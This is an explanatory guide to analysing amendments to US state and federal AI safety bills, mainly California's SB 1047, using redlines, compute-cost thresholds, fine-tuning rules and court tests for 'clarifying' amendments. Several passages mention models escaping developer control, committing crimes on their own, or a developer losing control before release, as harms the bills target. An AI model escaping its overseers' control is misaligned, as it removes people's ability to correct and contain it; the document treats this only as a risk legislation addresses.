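# Telling weakening amendments apart from legitimate fixes to AI bills

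## How AI safety bills are amended and why the changes are disputed

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that would require companies training the most capable AI models to assess and limit the risk that those models cause a catastrophe. Since 2024, legislators in several American states and in Congress have written such bills and amended them, often more than once. The people involved tend to disagree about what the amendments did.

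In August 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener agreed to a package of changes to his AI bill, SB 1047, just before a committee voted on it. Calvin, counsel for the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the supporters' view in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing that the cut in the state's power to seek penalties "clarifies and narrows the scope of liability" and still protects the public. The newsletter Platformer reported the same week, in *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, that the industry had "won some significant concessions". Wiener called the changes "very reasonable amendments" and believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic, an AI developer that had raised objections.

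Part of this disagreement is about which changes to count. Calvin listed nineteen, while Platformer named five, all of which lightened a burden on developers. Calvin's list includes those five, but it also has changes that tightened the bill, such as binding rules for auditors and public release of developers' safety plans. Both accounts are accurate, but either could mislead someone who read only that one. Platformer's omits the changes that made the bill stricter, and Calvin's uses the word "clarifies" for a real loss of enforcement power.

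### The bills and where they stand

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power at a cost of more than $100 million, and it let the state attorney general ask a court to block the release of an unsafe model. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that year after what MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, called major lobbying campaigns by the tech industry.

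In 2025, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The act remains law, and legislators elsewhere have borrowed heavily from it.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed a second bill that replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

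Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

Colorado's SB 24-205, from 2024, dealt with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending, not with catastrophe, but it is relevant here because the legislature replaced it outright. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it at the request of Elon Musk's company xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) described xAI's lawsuit as still pending in May.

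In Congress the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The stand-alone bill is drawn from their broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, LegiScan's legislative database showed no action on it beyond referral to two House committees (*US HB9925*, 2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by then (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then hold both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so the sponsors would probably have to start again under a different majority.

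### Where amendments enter

The simplest way to amend a bill is for its author to change it, as Wiener did with SB 1047 before August 2024 to address the concerns of developers who release their models openly. A committee can also press for changes by refusing to advance a bill until its author agrees to them. In practice, the two routes are hard to tell apart. Calvin's overview called the August changes author amendments, but they came as the bill was leaving the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and Wiener said he had "accepted" proposals from others. An amendment's official label is therefore weak evidence of who asked for it.

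After committee, the full chamber can amend the text again, usually near the end of the session. SB 1047 came out of committee in mid-August with a deadline at the end of the month, so anyone who wanted to check a further change had about two weeks at most. Late floor amendments aren't necessarily worse in substance, but they need careful reading because so few people have had time to read them.

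A governor can also bargain over changes, since a bill may fail without a signature. New York has a procedure for this. By custom, the legislature holds a bill back until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as the last days of the year. The governor agrees on changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor, signs the bill as it stands, and waits for the legislature to pass the changes in a second bill, which lawyers call a chapter amendment. MultiState estimated that Hochul had used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven, more than any earlier governor, for anything from technical adjustments to "significant dilutions". No rule forces the legislature to pass the agreed changes, although no legislature has yet broken such a deal. The governor has more leverage because inaction also kills a bill. The RAISE Act would have died by pocket veto if Hochul had not acted by the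 end of the year, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explained.

For about three months, the RAISE Act in New York's statute book differed from the version that everybody expected to apply. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on 2 January, says that it analyses the expected version. The enacted statute identified covered developers by their spending on computing, while the agreed text would use annual revenue of $500 million. Other accounts confused the two. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* told businesses that Hochul had signed "a revised version", but she signed the original on condition that it be changed later, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly reports. A redline, which marks what an amendment deletes from a bill and what it adds, therefore shows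 no changes between the June 2025 bill and the December 2025 statute. To show the changes, it has to compare the June 2025 bill with the March 2026 text.

Descriptions of the RAISE deal also split in the usual way. In her signing memo, Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The sponsors celebrated a win over millions of dollars of lobbying in their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, called the move towards California's law "a positive step". All three claimed the outcome as a success, which leaves open whether the law had become weaker.

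Legislators can also change a law years after passing it. Governor Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed Colorado's SB 24-205, and he soon set up a working group to revise it. Industry pushed hard for changes. xAI sued, and the attorney general agreed temporarily not to enforce the law. The legislature then passed a replacement by an overwhelming majority.

Congress can change the effect of a state law without amending its text, through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have suspended some state AI rules for three years. State legislators would not have voted on that change, and a redline of the state law would not have shown it.

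### The parts of a bill that an amendment can change

Most of these bills have the same six working parts. The table shows how Levi and colleagues describe them in Illinois's SB 315, next to a different choice legislators made in another bill.

| Part | Illinois SB 315 | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025: training cost over $100 million, with no revenue test |
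| What they must do | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, hire a yearly auditor, report incidents within 72 hours | California's SB 53: no yearly audit, and 15 days to report an incident |
| What triggers the duty | A foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025: 100 people |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general alone | RAISE Act as amended: the Department of Financial Services can write rules and enforce them |
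| The remedy | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Colorado's SB 26-189: 60 days to put a curable violation right before the state can act |
| The start date | 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

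The parts of a bill depend on each other, so an edit to one can make another ineffective. SB 315 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it arises from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If an amendment deleted the words about escaping control, every duty, penalty and date in the table would stay the same. But developers could leave loss of control out of their frameworks, and an auditor would have no ground to object.

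### Fix, loss, mixed amendment and concession

Words like "gutted" and "clarified" mix what an amendment does with how the speaker feels about it. Four narrower terms help separate the two. The examples all use an invented bill that requires developers to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours of when they happen, including near misses in which nobody is harmed.

- A fix cures a real defect without releasing conduct that the bill was meant to reach. Example: the 72 hours now run from the developer's discovery of the incident, because nobody can report what they do not yet know about.
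- A loss releases such conduct, or makes a duty harder to enforce, without curing a defect. Example: developers now have to report only incidents in which somebody died.
- A mixed amendment cures a real defect but removes more than the cure needs. Example: the 72 hours now run from the day the chief executive certifies in writing that an incident took place, so a company can put off the report by putting off the certificate.
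- A concession is a loss that the bill's supporters accept knowingly to get it passed or signed. Example: the sponsor gives up reports of near misses, and thinks this a mistake, because the governor will otherwise veto the bill.

The first three terms describe effects, regardless of motive. A lobbyist who cares only about a client's costs may propose a fix, and a sincere supporter of the bill may draft a loss by accident. But whether a change is a concession depends on what the bill's supporters knew and what they got in return. Journalists use the word more loosely, for anything one side gives up, so some of the "concessions" that Platformer counted in August 2024 could turn out to be fixes.

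The definitions depend on what a bill "was meant to reach", and people can honestly disagree about that. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want it to cover a handful of companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defends tying coverage to large research budgets because this spares start-ups. If the purpose is to control risks from the biggest developers, an amendment that exempts a small firm the bill covered by accident is a fix. Someone who thinks the purpose is to control any model capable of mass harm, whoever built it, will call the same amendment a weakening. Close reading won't settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about the aim of the law.

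A bill's length is a poor guide to how much it protects people, because added words can either exempt things from the bill or tighten it. Colorado's SB 26-189 has a long list of tools that it does not regulate, from antivirus software to spreadsheets, and each new entry would narrow the law further. SB 1047 excluded harm done with publicly accessible information, but an August 2024 amendment added wording that limited this exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably access. As an example, Calvin said the bill would count harm from releasing a bioweapon that an expert pieced together from obscure virology papers, even though the papers are public.

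A narrower duty can protect more people than a broad one if it is easier to enforce. A ban on "unsafe" models is broader than a requirement to test for three named dangers and publish the results. But a developer can argue for years about what "unsafe" means, whereas a missing test report is easy to prove. The narrower rule protects more people only if the three dangers are the ones that matter, so the list of dangers deserves as much attention as what developers must do about them.

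Lawsuits and vetoes further complicate the comparison. A broad law protects nobody while a court has frozen it, which is a serious argument for narrowing it. That argument is not decisive in Colorado, where the court order required the attorney general to hold off on enforcing both SB 24-205 and any law that replaced it in the same session. Similarly, a weakened bill that becomes law does more than a stronger one that fails to become law. But this reasoning would excuse almost any cut unless it is limited to cuts that actually secure the governor's signature. Wiener made substantial concessions in August 2024, and Newsom still vetoed SB 1047.

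## Working out what an amendment changes

Press releases and news reports seldom fully describe what an amendment does, so the analysis has to start from the text. The analysis has five steps.

1. Get both official texts, the one before the amendment and the one after.
2. Make a redline of the two.
3. Find every definition that changed and read each clause that uses the defined term.
4. List the changed cases, meaning concrete situations that the law would treat differently after the amendment.
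5. Mark the changed cases that involve the harms the bill was written to prevent.

Working out what an amendment changed requires comparing the right two versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists versions of SB 1047 dated 5 June, 20 June and 3 July 2024. To see what Wiener changed on 5 June, a reader has to compare that version with the previous one, dated 16 May. Comparing the May and July versions would mix his changes with those of two committees.

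California marks deleted words with strikethrough, which disappears when someone copies the bill as plain text. In one plain-text copy of the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer must "reasonably exclude the possibility provide reasonable assurance" that a model lacks dangerous abilities. The first four quoted words are the old standard, which the last three replaced.

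A good description of a case that the amendment changes names the developer, what it does, and the result under the original and amended texts. For example, a company spends $20 million on a model that can help design a bioweapon. The original text required the company to write a safety plan, and the amended text does not. Anyone who can't describe the case this plainly has probably misunderstood the clause.

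SB 1047 listed the harms it was meant to prevent: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage, crimes an AI commits on its own that cause as much damage, and threats of comparable severity. If an amendment changes how the bill treats a case that doesn't lead towards any of these harms, the change may still greatly affect a company's costs, but it is weak evidence that the bill protects people less.

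### The threshold for a covered model

The bill's main duties applied only to a "covered model", so nearly everything else depended on that definition. The May text covered a model if its developer had trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that make up training. It also covered a model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

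On 5 June, Wiener deleted the second way and added a condition to the first. The computing power also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them at the time of training. Both conditions remained in the bill through the next two committees, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quoted them from the 3 July text.

Zvi Mowshowitz published a clause-by-clause reading, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the same week. He called this change "The Big Flip" and wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." Under the old definition, the bill would have covered cheaper models as better algorithms let them match the 2024 standard. Under the new one, cheaper chips would let a developer do more training before reaching $100 million.

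The size of the effect depends on what 10²⁶ operations cost. Mowshowitz took his figure of $70 million from *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip could do 2,000 trillion operations a second at its peak and would reach 40% of that in practice. That is 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 each.

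If 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, then $100 million buys about 1.43 × 10²⁶. If prices halve, it buys about 2.86 × 10²⁶. A developer could then train a model with almost three times the number of operations stated in the bill and still not be covered by it.

Prices have not fallen that steadily. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reported that a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the rise to a jump in demand for AI services and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found that the cloud provider Runpod had raised its list price from $3.29 to $3.99 since August. The table applies Clark's method to these prices.

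| H100 price per hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | What $100 million buys | New models are covered above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (Clark's assumption, 2024) | $69 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 (half of that) | $35 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.70 (October 2025) | $59 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| $2.35 (March 2026) | $82 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| $3.99 (one provider, October 2026) | $139 million | 0.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

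These rows mix one-year contracts with list prices, and newer chips may do the same work for less. The bill had the same problem because it did not specify which chip or contract length to use for the "average market price". It left the assessment to the developer, who would have had a reason to choose the lowest defensible figure.

Clark's other assumptions matter as much as the price. He suggested multiplying by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which brings the cost of 10²⁶ operations to $104 million. On that figure, the cost condition would have changed nothing in 2024. The result is similar for an actual training run, that of xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $490 million, or $98 million for each 10²⁶. So the cost condition may have raised the threshold by only about 2% for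 a developer working at xAI's efficiency, though both estimates are rough.

### Which developers the change would have released

Few known models fall in the gap between 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Epoch AI's 2025 list has 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Among those it could estimate, only xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, were above 10²⁶. Grok 3 is covered at every price in the table, while Claude Opus 4 is covered at $2 an hour but not at $1.70. The list is out of date, but developers publish little about the computing used to train newer models, and in July 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

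Deleting the similar-performance test probably exempted more models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how a cheaper model can match an expensive one. Most of a model's cost used to come from pre-training, the initial run over a huge body of text. Around September 2024, researchers found better methods for post-training, the stage that follows. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model trained for $22 million performs as well as one trained for $202 million.

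OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks although OpenAI very likely trained it with less computing power. GPT-5's training may have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but this is uncertain. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 0.64 × 10²⁶ operations, but in a later article it assumes that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training the model, enough for well over 10²⁶ operations at Clark's price. GPT-5 would almost certainly have met the deleted test. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5, although Grok 4's training run was much larger.

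The other developers the amendment exempts are those that follow the leaders with smaller training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot is a likely example, if it trained its open-weight Kimi K2 for under $100 million. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2 level with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on its capabilities index.

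Some of the exempted developers could also be rich, because the bill's threshold was based on the cost of training one model, not the size of the company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of released models. A company that divided a $900 million computing budget the same way would spend about $90 million on final training runs and could stay just under the threshold.

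Mowshowitz nevertheless hoped the practical loss would be small because of the limited duty exemption. This let a developer certify that a covered model had no hazardous capability, for example because it was no more capable than another exempt model. He reasoned that anyone spending $100 million to train a model in 2026 would be behind somebody with a larger budget, and could have claimed the exemption anyway.

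This reasoning works only while the larger model is harmless. If the leading models can help with a bioweapon, the developer of a cheaper model that matches them can't justify an exemption by comparing it to an exempt model. The May text placed the full set of duties on that developer and the June text placed none, so the change removed duties in a case involving the harms the bill was written to prevent.

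There were also good reasons to drop the similar-performance test. A developer needs to know before training whether a law applies, and it cannot run benchmarks on a model that doesn't exist yet. The standard was also fixed at the 2024 level, so it would have covered more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, without counting models that reach the same ability with less compute.

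But the 10²⁶ threshold alone would have resolved the uncertainty. The $100 million condition made coverage harder to predict, because it made coverage depend on a market price. It also gave small companies an assurance that the bill would never cover them. In MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener describes the bill as focused on "well-resourced developers". Whether excluding small companies was a loss depends on whom the bill was meant to cover, as with the FRONTIER Act.

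### Responsibility for other people's models

Wiener's other major change concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. The May text defined a "derivative model" as any copy of another model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. The only exception was a model trained entirely independently. The main duties fell on the original model's developer. Before releasing the model, the developer had to set up reasonable safeguards against people using derivatives to cause critical harm, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained.

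Applying the definition to those duties produces an odd result. Suppose company A publishes a model, and company B trains it for ten times as long until it can design weapons. Under the May text, B's model would still have been a derivative, so A would have been responsible for it and B would have had almost no duties, even though B did most of the training and A could not have tested the model before B made it.

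Under the June text, B's model no longer counted as a derivative if B's fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power that went into the original. A also had to give B enough information to calculate that threshold. Mowshowitz called this "The Big Fix" and said it was essentially what he had suggested. The amendment ended A's responsibility for models that were mainly someone else's work and left A responsible for lighter changes, such as stripping out safeguards, which a developer can foresee.

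He also acknowledged that corner cases remained, and working through some examples turns up several.

- **Nobody may be responsible.** Suppose A used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and B adds 0.6 × 10²⁶, or 30%. B's model is no longer a derivative. If only B's own training counts towards the threshold, it isn't a covered model either. If A's training counts too, the total is 2.6 × 10²⁶ and B has the full set of duties. The June text could support either reading.
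- **Several companies may share the work.** If B adds 15% and C then adds another 15%, neither has passed 25% alone, but together they have. The text did not say whether to add them up.
- **The line rises with the size of the original.** For a model as large as Grok 4, 25% is 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost about $87 million at Clark's price. Another company could spend $80 million on further training and leave the original developer responsible for the result.
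- **Small changes can be dangerous.** The 25% line measures effort, and a model's behaviour can change long before anyone reaches it.

The last point troubled the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which took up the bill next. Its hearing analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), compared the amount of text used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behavior. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. OpenAI has said that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as many. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety for every amount of fine-tuning between that and the limit.

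Both parts of Wiener's June package therefore moved responsibility away from developers. The 25% rule mostly moved it to whoever had done the dangerous work, so it is close to a fix, though B's model might not be covered. The new threshold removed responsibility from developers without assigning it to anyone else.

### Testing the label "clarify and strengthen"

The privacy committee approved its own amendments on 18 June by eight votes to none, and they entered the bill on 20 June, according to Plural Policy's bill history. The committee wrote in its analysis that the amendments "clarify and strengthen" the bill, but its redline shows that some changes strengthen it and others weaken it.

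The amendments most clearly strengthened the bill's auditing rules. The earlier text had only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The new text required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited third-party auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee also closed a loophole that let a developer avoid most duties by copying its own model onto other hardware and treating the copy as a derivative.

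Deleting the limited duty exemption is harder to judge. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not use the exemption, because they had to show that a model was safe before they had trained it. The Chamber overstated the problem slightly, since the bill also let developers claim the exemption after training, once they had tested the model. The committee responded by abolishing the exemption, so that every covered model needed a safety plan and a risk assessment.

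The deletion affects two kinds of model. If a model really is harmless, its developer takes on new costs and the public gains almost nothing. If the developer wrongly believes the model is harmless, the new duties might reveal the mistake. So the deletion made the bill stricter, but it improved safety less than the number of newly burdened models would suggest.

The committee also replaced the 25% rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute became the developer of a new covered model, regardless of cost, although a later amendment added a $10 million minimum. The change removed the gap in which neither A nor B was responsible. It also lowered the threshold for fine-tuning models whose original training took more than 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the two rules agree. For a model the size of Grok 4, the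 fine-tuner became responsible after about $21 million of further training, compared with about $87 million under the 25% rule.

Other changes loosened the bill. The June text barred developers from starting to train a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The committee replaced this with a duty to take reasonable measures against such risks. It kept the ban on releasing a dangerous model or using it commercially, and made the wording firmer, but a developer could now train one and use it internally. This matters because a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it. The committee did not discuss the removal of the training ban in its explanation of the amendments.

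The requirement for developers to "implement" all covered official guidance also became a requirement only to "consider" it. A company could read the federal standards institute's advice on testing for bioweapons, reject it, and still comply with that clause.

The committee also rewrote the exclusion for harms that people could cause without the model. The old wording excluded a harm unless it would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee worried that this would exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, since the robot's maker could as easily have used a knife. The new wording, which the committee called imperfect, excluded harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". This no longer excluded the robot's attacks, but it did exclude harm from information in obscure public papers, a gap that the August amendments narrowed.

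A new power to update the thresholds would mostly have allowed the bill to cover fewer models, even though it looked neutral. From 2027, a state body called the Frontier Model Division could raise or lower the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it could not change the $100 million cost condition. If $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ adds no models, because every model that meets the cost condition already exceeds both figures. Raising it to 10²⁷ would exempt many models. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the cost condition if cheaper models proved dangerous.

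The next table follows five cases through the three texts.

| Case | 16 May | 5 June | Committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model uses 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations, performs like a 10²⁶ model from 2024, and can help make a bioweapon | Full duties | No duties | No duties |
| A new model uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations and is weaker than a model already exempt as harmless | Exempt, with a certificate | Exempt, with a certificate | Full duties |
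| B adds 30% more training to A's published model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | A is responsible | A is not responsible; B may not be | B is responsible |
| A developer cannot rule out that a covered model will cause critical harm during training | Must not start | Must not start | May start after taking reasonable measures |
| A developer runs an unaltered copy of its own dangerous model | Most duties do not apply | Most duties do not apply | Full duties |

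Within about five weeks, the two rounds of amendments in the first two rows removed the bill's duties for cheap models that might be dangerous and added duties for expensive models that were probably harmless. Looking at either round alone would miss this combined effect. The committee's label fits its changes to auditing and release, but not its changes to training and guidance.

### Common mistakes

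Summaries cause many of the errors. Wiener's June amendments changed what the civil penalty of 10% of a model's cost was based on, but MultiState wrote that they had "clarified" the penalty. The base changed from the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, in the May text to the market price of the computing power used to train it. Mowshowitz welcomed this because developers could no longer shrink the penalty with creative accounting. But if development costs included experiments and failed runs, the new base could also be much smaller, perhaps a tenth of the old one on Epoch's figures for OpenAI. Official summaries can be wrong too. Two weeks after the change, the privacy committee's summary still described the penalty as a share of development cost.

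Counting deleted words is as misleading as going by a bill's length. The committee made the bill stricter when it struck out several hundred words to remove the limited duty exemption, and looser when it struck out a single sentence about starting to train dangerous models.

Changes inside a definition are the easiest to miss. The bill's definition of "hazardous capability" originally covered a model that enabled a listed harm that would be much harder to cause without access to a covered model. The 5 June text added "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" after the words "covered model". A model that gave an attacker no more help than existing exempt models could therefore stop counting as hazardous. This affected the safety plan, the testing rules and the ban on release, although the wording of those clauses on this point stayed the same. Mowshowitz thought the change was an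 improvement and credited another reader, Charles Foster, with pointing out its effect.

Tracing definitions through a bill can also reveal clauses that an amendment has broken by accident. When Wiener deleted the similar-performance test, he also removed the benchmarks from the definition of a covered model. The quickest route to the limited duty exemption still required lower performance on "all benchmarks relevant under" that definition, which no longer contained any. A developer could have argued that the requirement was now empty, and an opponent could have argued that nobody could meet it. The missing benchmarks stopped mattering two weeks later, when the privacy committee deleted the exemption. The same definition had also contained an earlier drafting error. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, previous amendments had failed to remove the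 words "in 2024".

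## Checking whether a drafting error was real

The leftover words "in 2024" in SB 1047 were plainly a mistake, and removing them doesn't weaken the bill. Most claimed corrections are harder to judge, because a lobbyist who wants to remove a duty has an incentive to call it a drafting error. Courts have long faced a similar problem, because legislatures often describe an amendment to a statute as a clarification and judges have to decide whether it really is one.

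### How courts tell a clarification from a change

The distinction matters in lawsuits about events before the amendment. If the new wording only clarifies what the statute already meant, it applies to those events. If it changes the law, courts presume that it applies only to later ones. Calling an amendment a clarification can therefore help one side a lot, and it takes almost no effort. The usual clause declares that the amendments do not change existing law, and Micheli (2024), writing for people who draft California bills, called it "straightforward and easy to draft".

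The clearest example of how judges decide is the Eleventh Circuit's *Cortes v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1999), which concerned a 1995 plane crash near Cali, Colombia. A treaty capped what the airline owed the victims' families unless it had committed "willful misconduct". The trial judge ruled that an extreme and obvious lapse by the pilots was enough, even if they had not realised the danger. During the appeal, the United States joined a protocol that replaced "willful misconduct" with intent to cause damage, or recklessness "with knowledge that damage would probably result". The appeals court had to decide whether the knowledge requirement was new.

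The judges considered whether the old wording had been ambiguous, whether the people who enacted the amendment had declared it a clarification, and whether that declaration fitted a reasonable reading of the original text. The old wording had been ambiguous. One American appeals court had upheld findings of willful misconduct without finding that the airline knew of the danger, while another required knowledge. Swiss courts also required it, but French and German courts did not. The protocol contained no declaration either way, but a Senate committee had reported that the new wording "does not modify the scope of the standard", and the State Department agreed. The records of the original 1929 negotiations were unclear but did not contradict this view. The court concluded that the protocol clarified the treaty.

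Two parts of the judges' reasoning are useful to anyone reading a redline. The judges rejected the inference that if an amendment adds a requirement, the old text must have lacked it. They also gave less weight to a committee's statement about an amendment than to a statement in the amendment itself. Even so, the "clarification" meant that the families' representatives lost their early win on willful misconduct and had to prove at trial what the pilots knew. SGR Law describes a later case in which the same court ruled that a 2014 amendment to a time limit on lawsuits was a change, not a clarification, so the plaintiffs could not benefit from it.

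California's courts also consider how quickly the legislature acted. In *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), a lender was still owed money after foreclosing on a shopping centre and tried to collect part of it from another bank that had guaranteed payment. An appeals court ruled in December 1993 that the other bank could refuse to pay. By September 1994, the legislature had passed an urgent bill to "confirm and clarify" that a bank in that position had to pay. The California Supreme Court accepted that this was a clarification, partly because the legislature had reacted promptly to a new question. But it stressed that a legislature's account of what an existing statute means is "neither binding nor conclusive".

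The Supreme Court of California rejected the label in *McClung v. EDD* (2004). McClung had sued a state agency, the Employment Development Department, and a coworker over harassment. In 1999, the court ruled in another case that California's employment discrimination law did not make ordinary coworkers personally liable. The legislature then amended the law to make them liable, and wrote that the provisions of the subdivision doing so "are declaratory of existing law". McClung argued that coworkers had therefore been liable all along.

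The court disagreed. It had already given the statute a final interpretation, and although the legislature could change the law, it had no power to decide what the old law had meant. The label was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the legislature had added those words in 1987 to describe a different amendment, and they were still in the subdivision when the legislature made coworkers liable in 2000. Statements in the legislative history that the new amendment would "clarify" the law did not help McClung either, because they may have meant only that the law needed clarifying. Justice Moreno, who dissented in part, agreed that the amendment changed the law, but he thought the label showed that the legislature wanted the change to cover past cases.

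The Supreme Court of California reached a different result in *Carter v. Dept. of Veterans Affairs*. While the case was before the court, the legislature amended the same law to mention harassment by people who are not employees, and stated that it meant "to construe and clarify" existing law. The court accepted that description. So a declared clarification can be genuine, but judges check it against the history of the text. Readers of an AI bill can do the same, starting by identifying which edit the label describes, because "clarifying amendments" may be accurate about one edit in a package and wrong about another.

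### Obvious errors and how the EU corrects them

American courts can also correct a scrivener's error, a slip in writing down the text, such as a missing word or a reference to the wrong section. They do this only when both the mistake and the correct wording are obvious. If the odd result could be a deliberate compromise, they normally leave it for the legislature. An amendment that makes a correction a court would have made anyway is one of the clearest kinds of legitimate fix.

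The European Union has a formal procedure for correcting mistakes in its laws, called a corrigendum, and used it on the AI Act in April 2024. When Parliament voted on the act in March, lawyer-linguists, who check the legal and linguistic precision of EU laws, were still revising the text (CECE's *Artificial Intelligence*). According to Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Notes* (2024), they polished the text, corrected errors and adjusted numbering and references. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) gives much the same list. Members of Parliament raised no objection on 24 April, which was enough to approve the corrected text (Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024)). The procedure is routine, and Parliament approved twenty corrigenda in one day that September (Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament approves legislative proposals under corrigenda procedure*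 (2024)).

Later corrigenda to the AI Act show that one missing word can reverse a passage's meaning. In September 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) corrected nine language versions. The German definition of a biometric categorisation system lacked the word "nicht" (not), so it covered only systems that were a minor part of another commercial service, which the legislators had meant to exclude. In December, the Council inserted the same missing word in the Dutch version, where an explanatory passage had included online spaces in a definition on the ground that they are not physical spaces.

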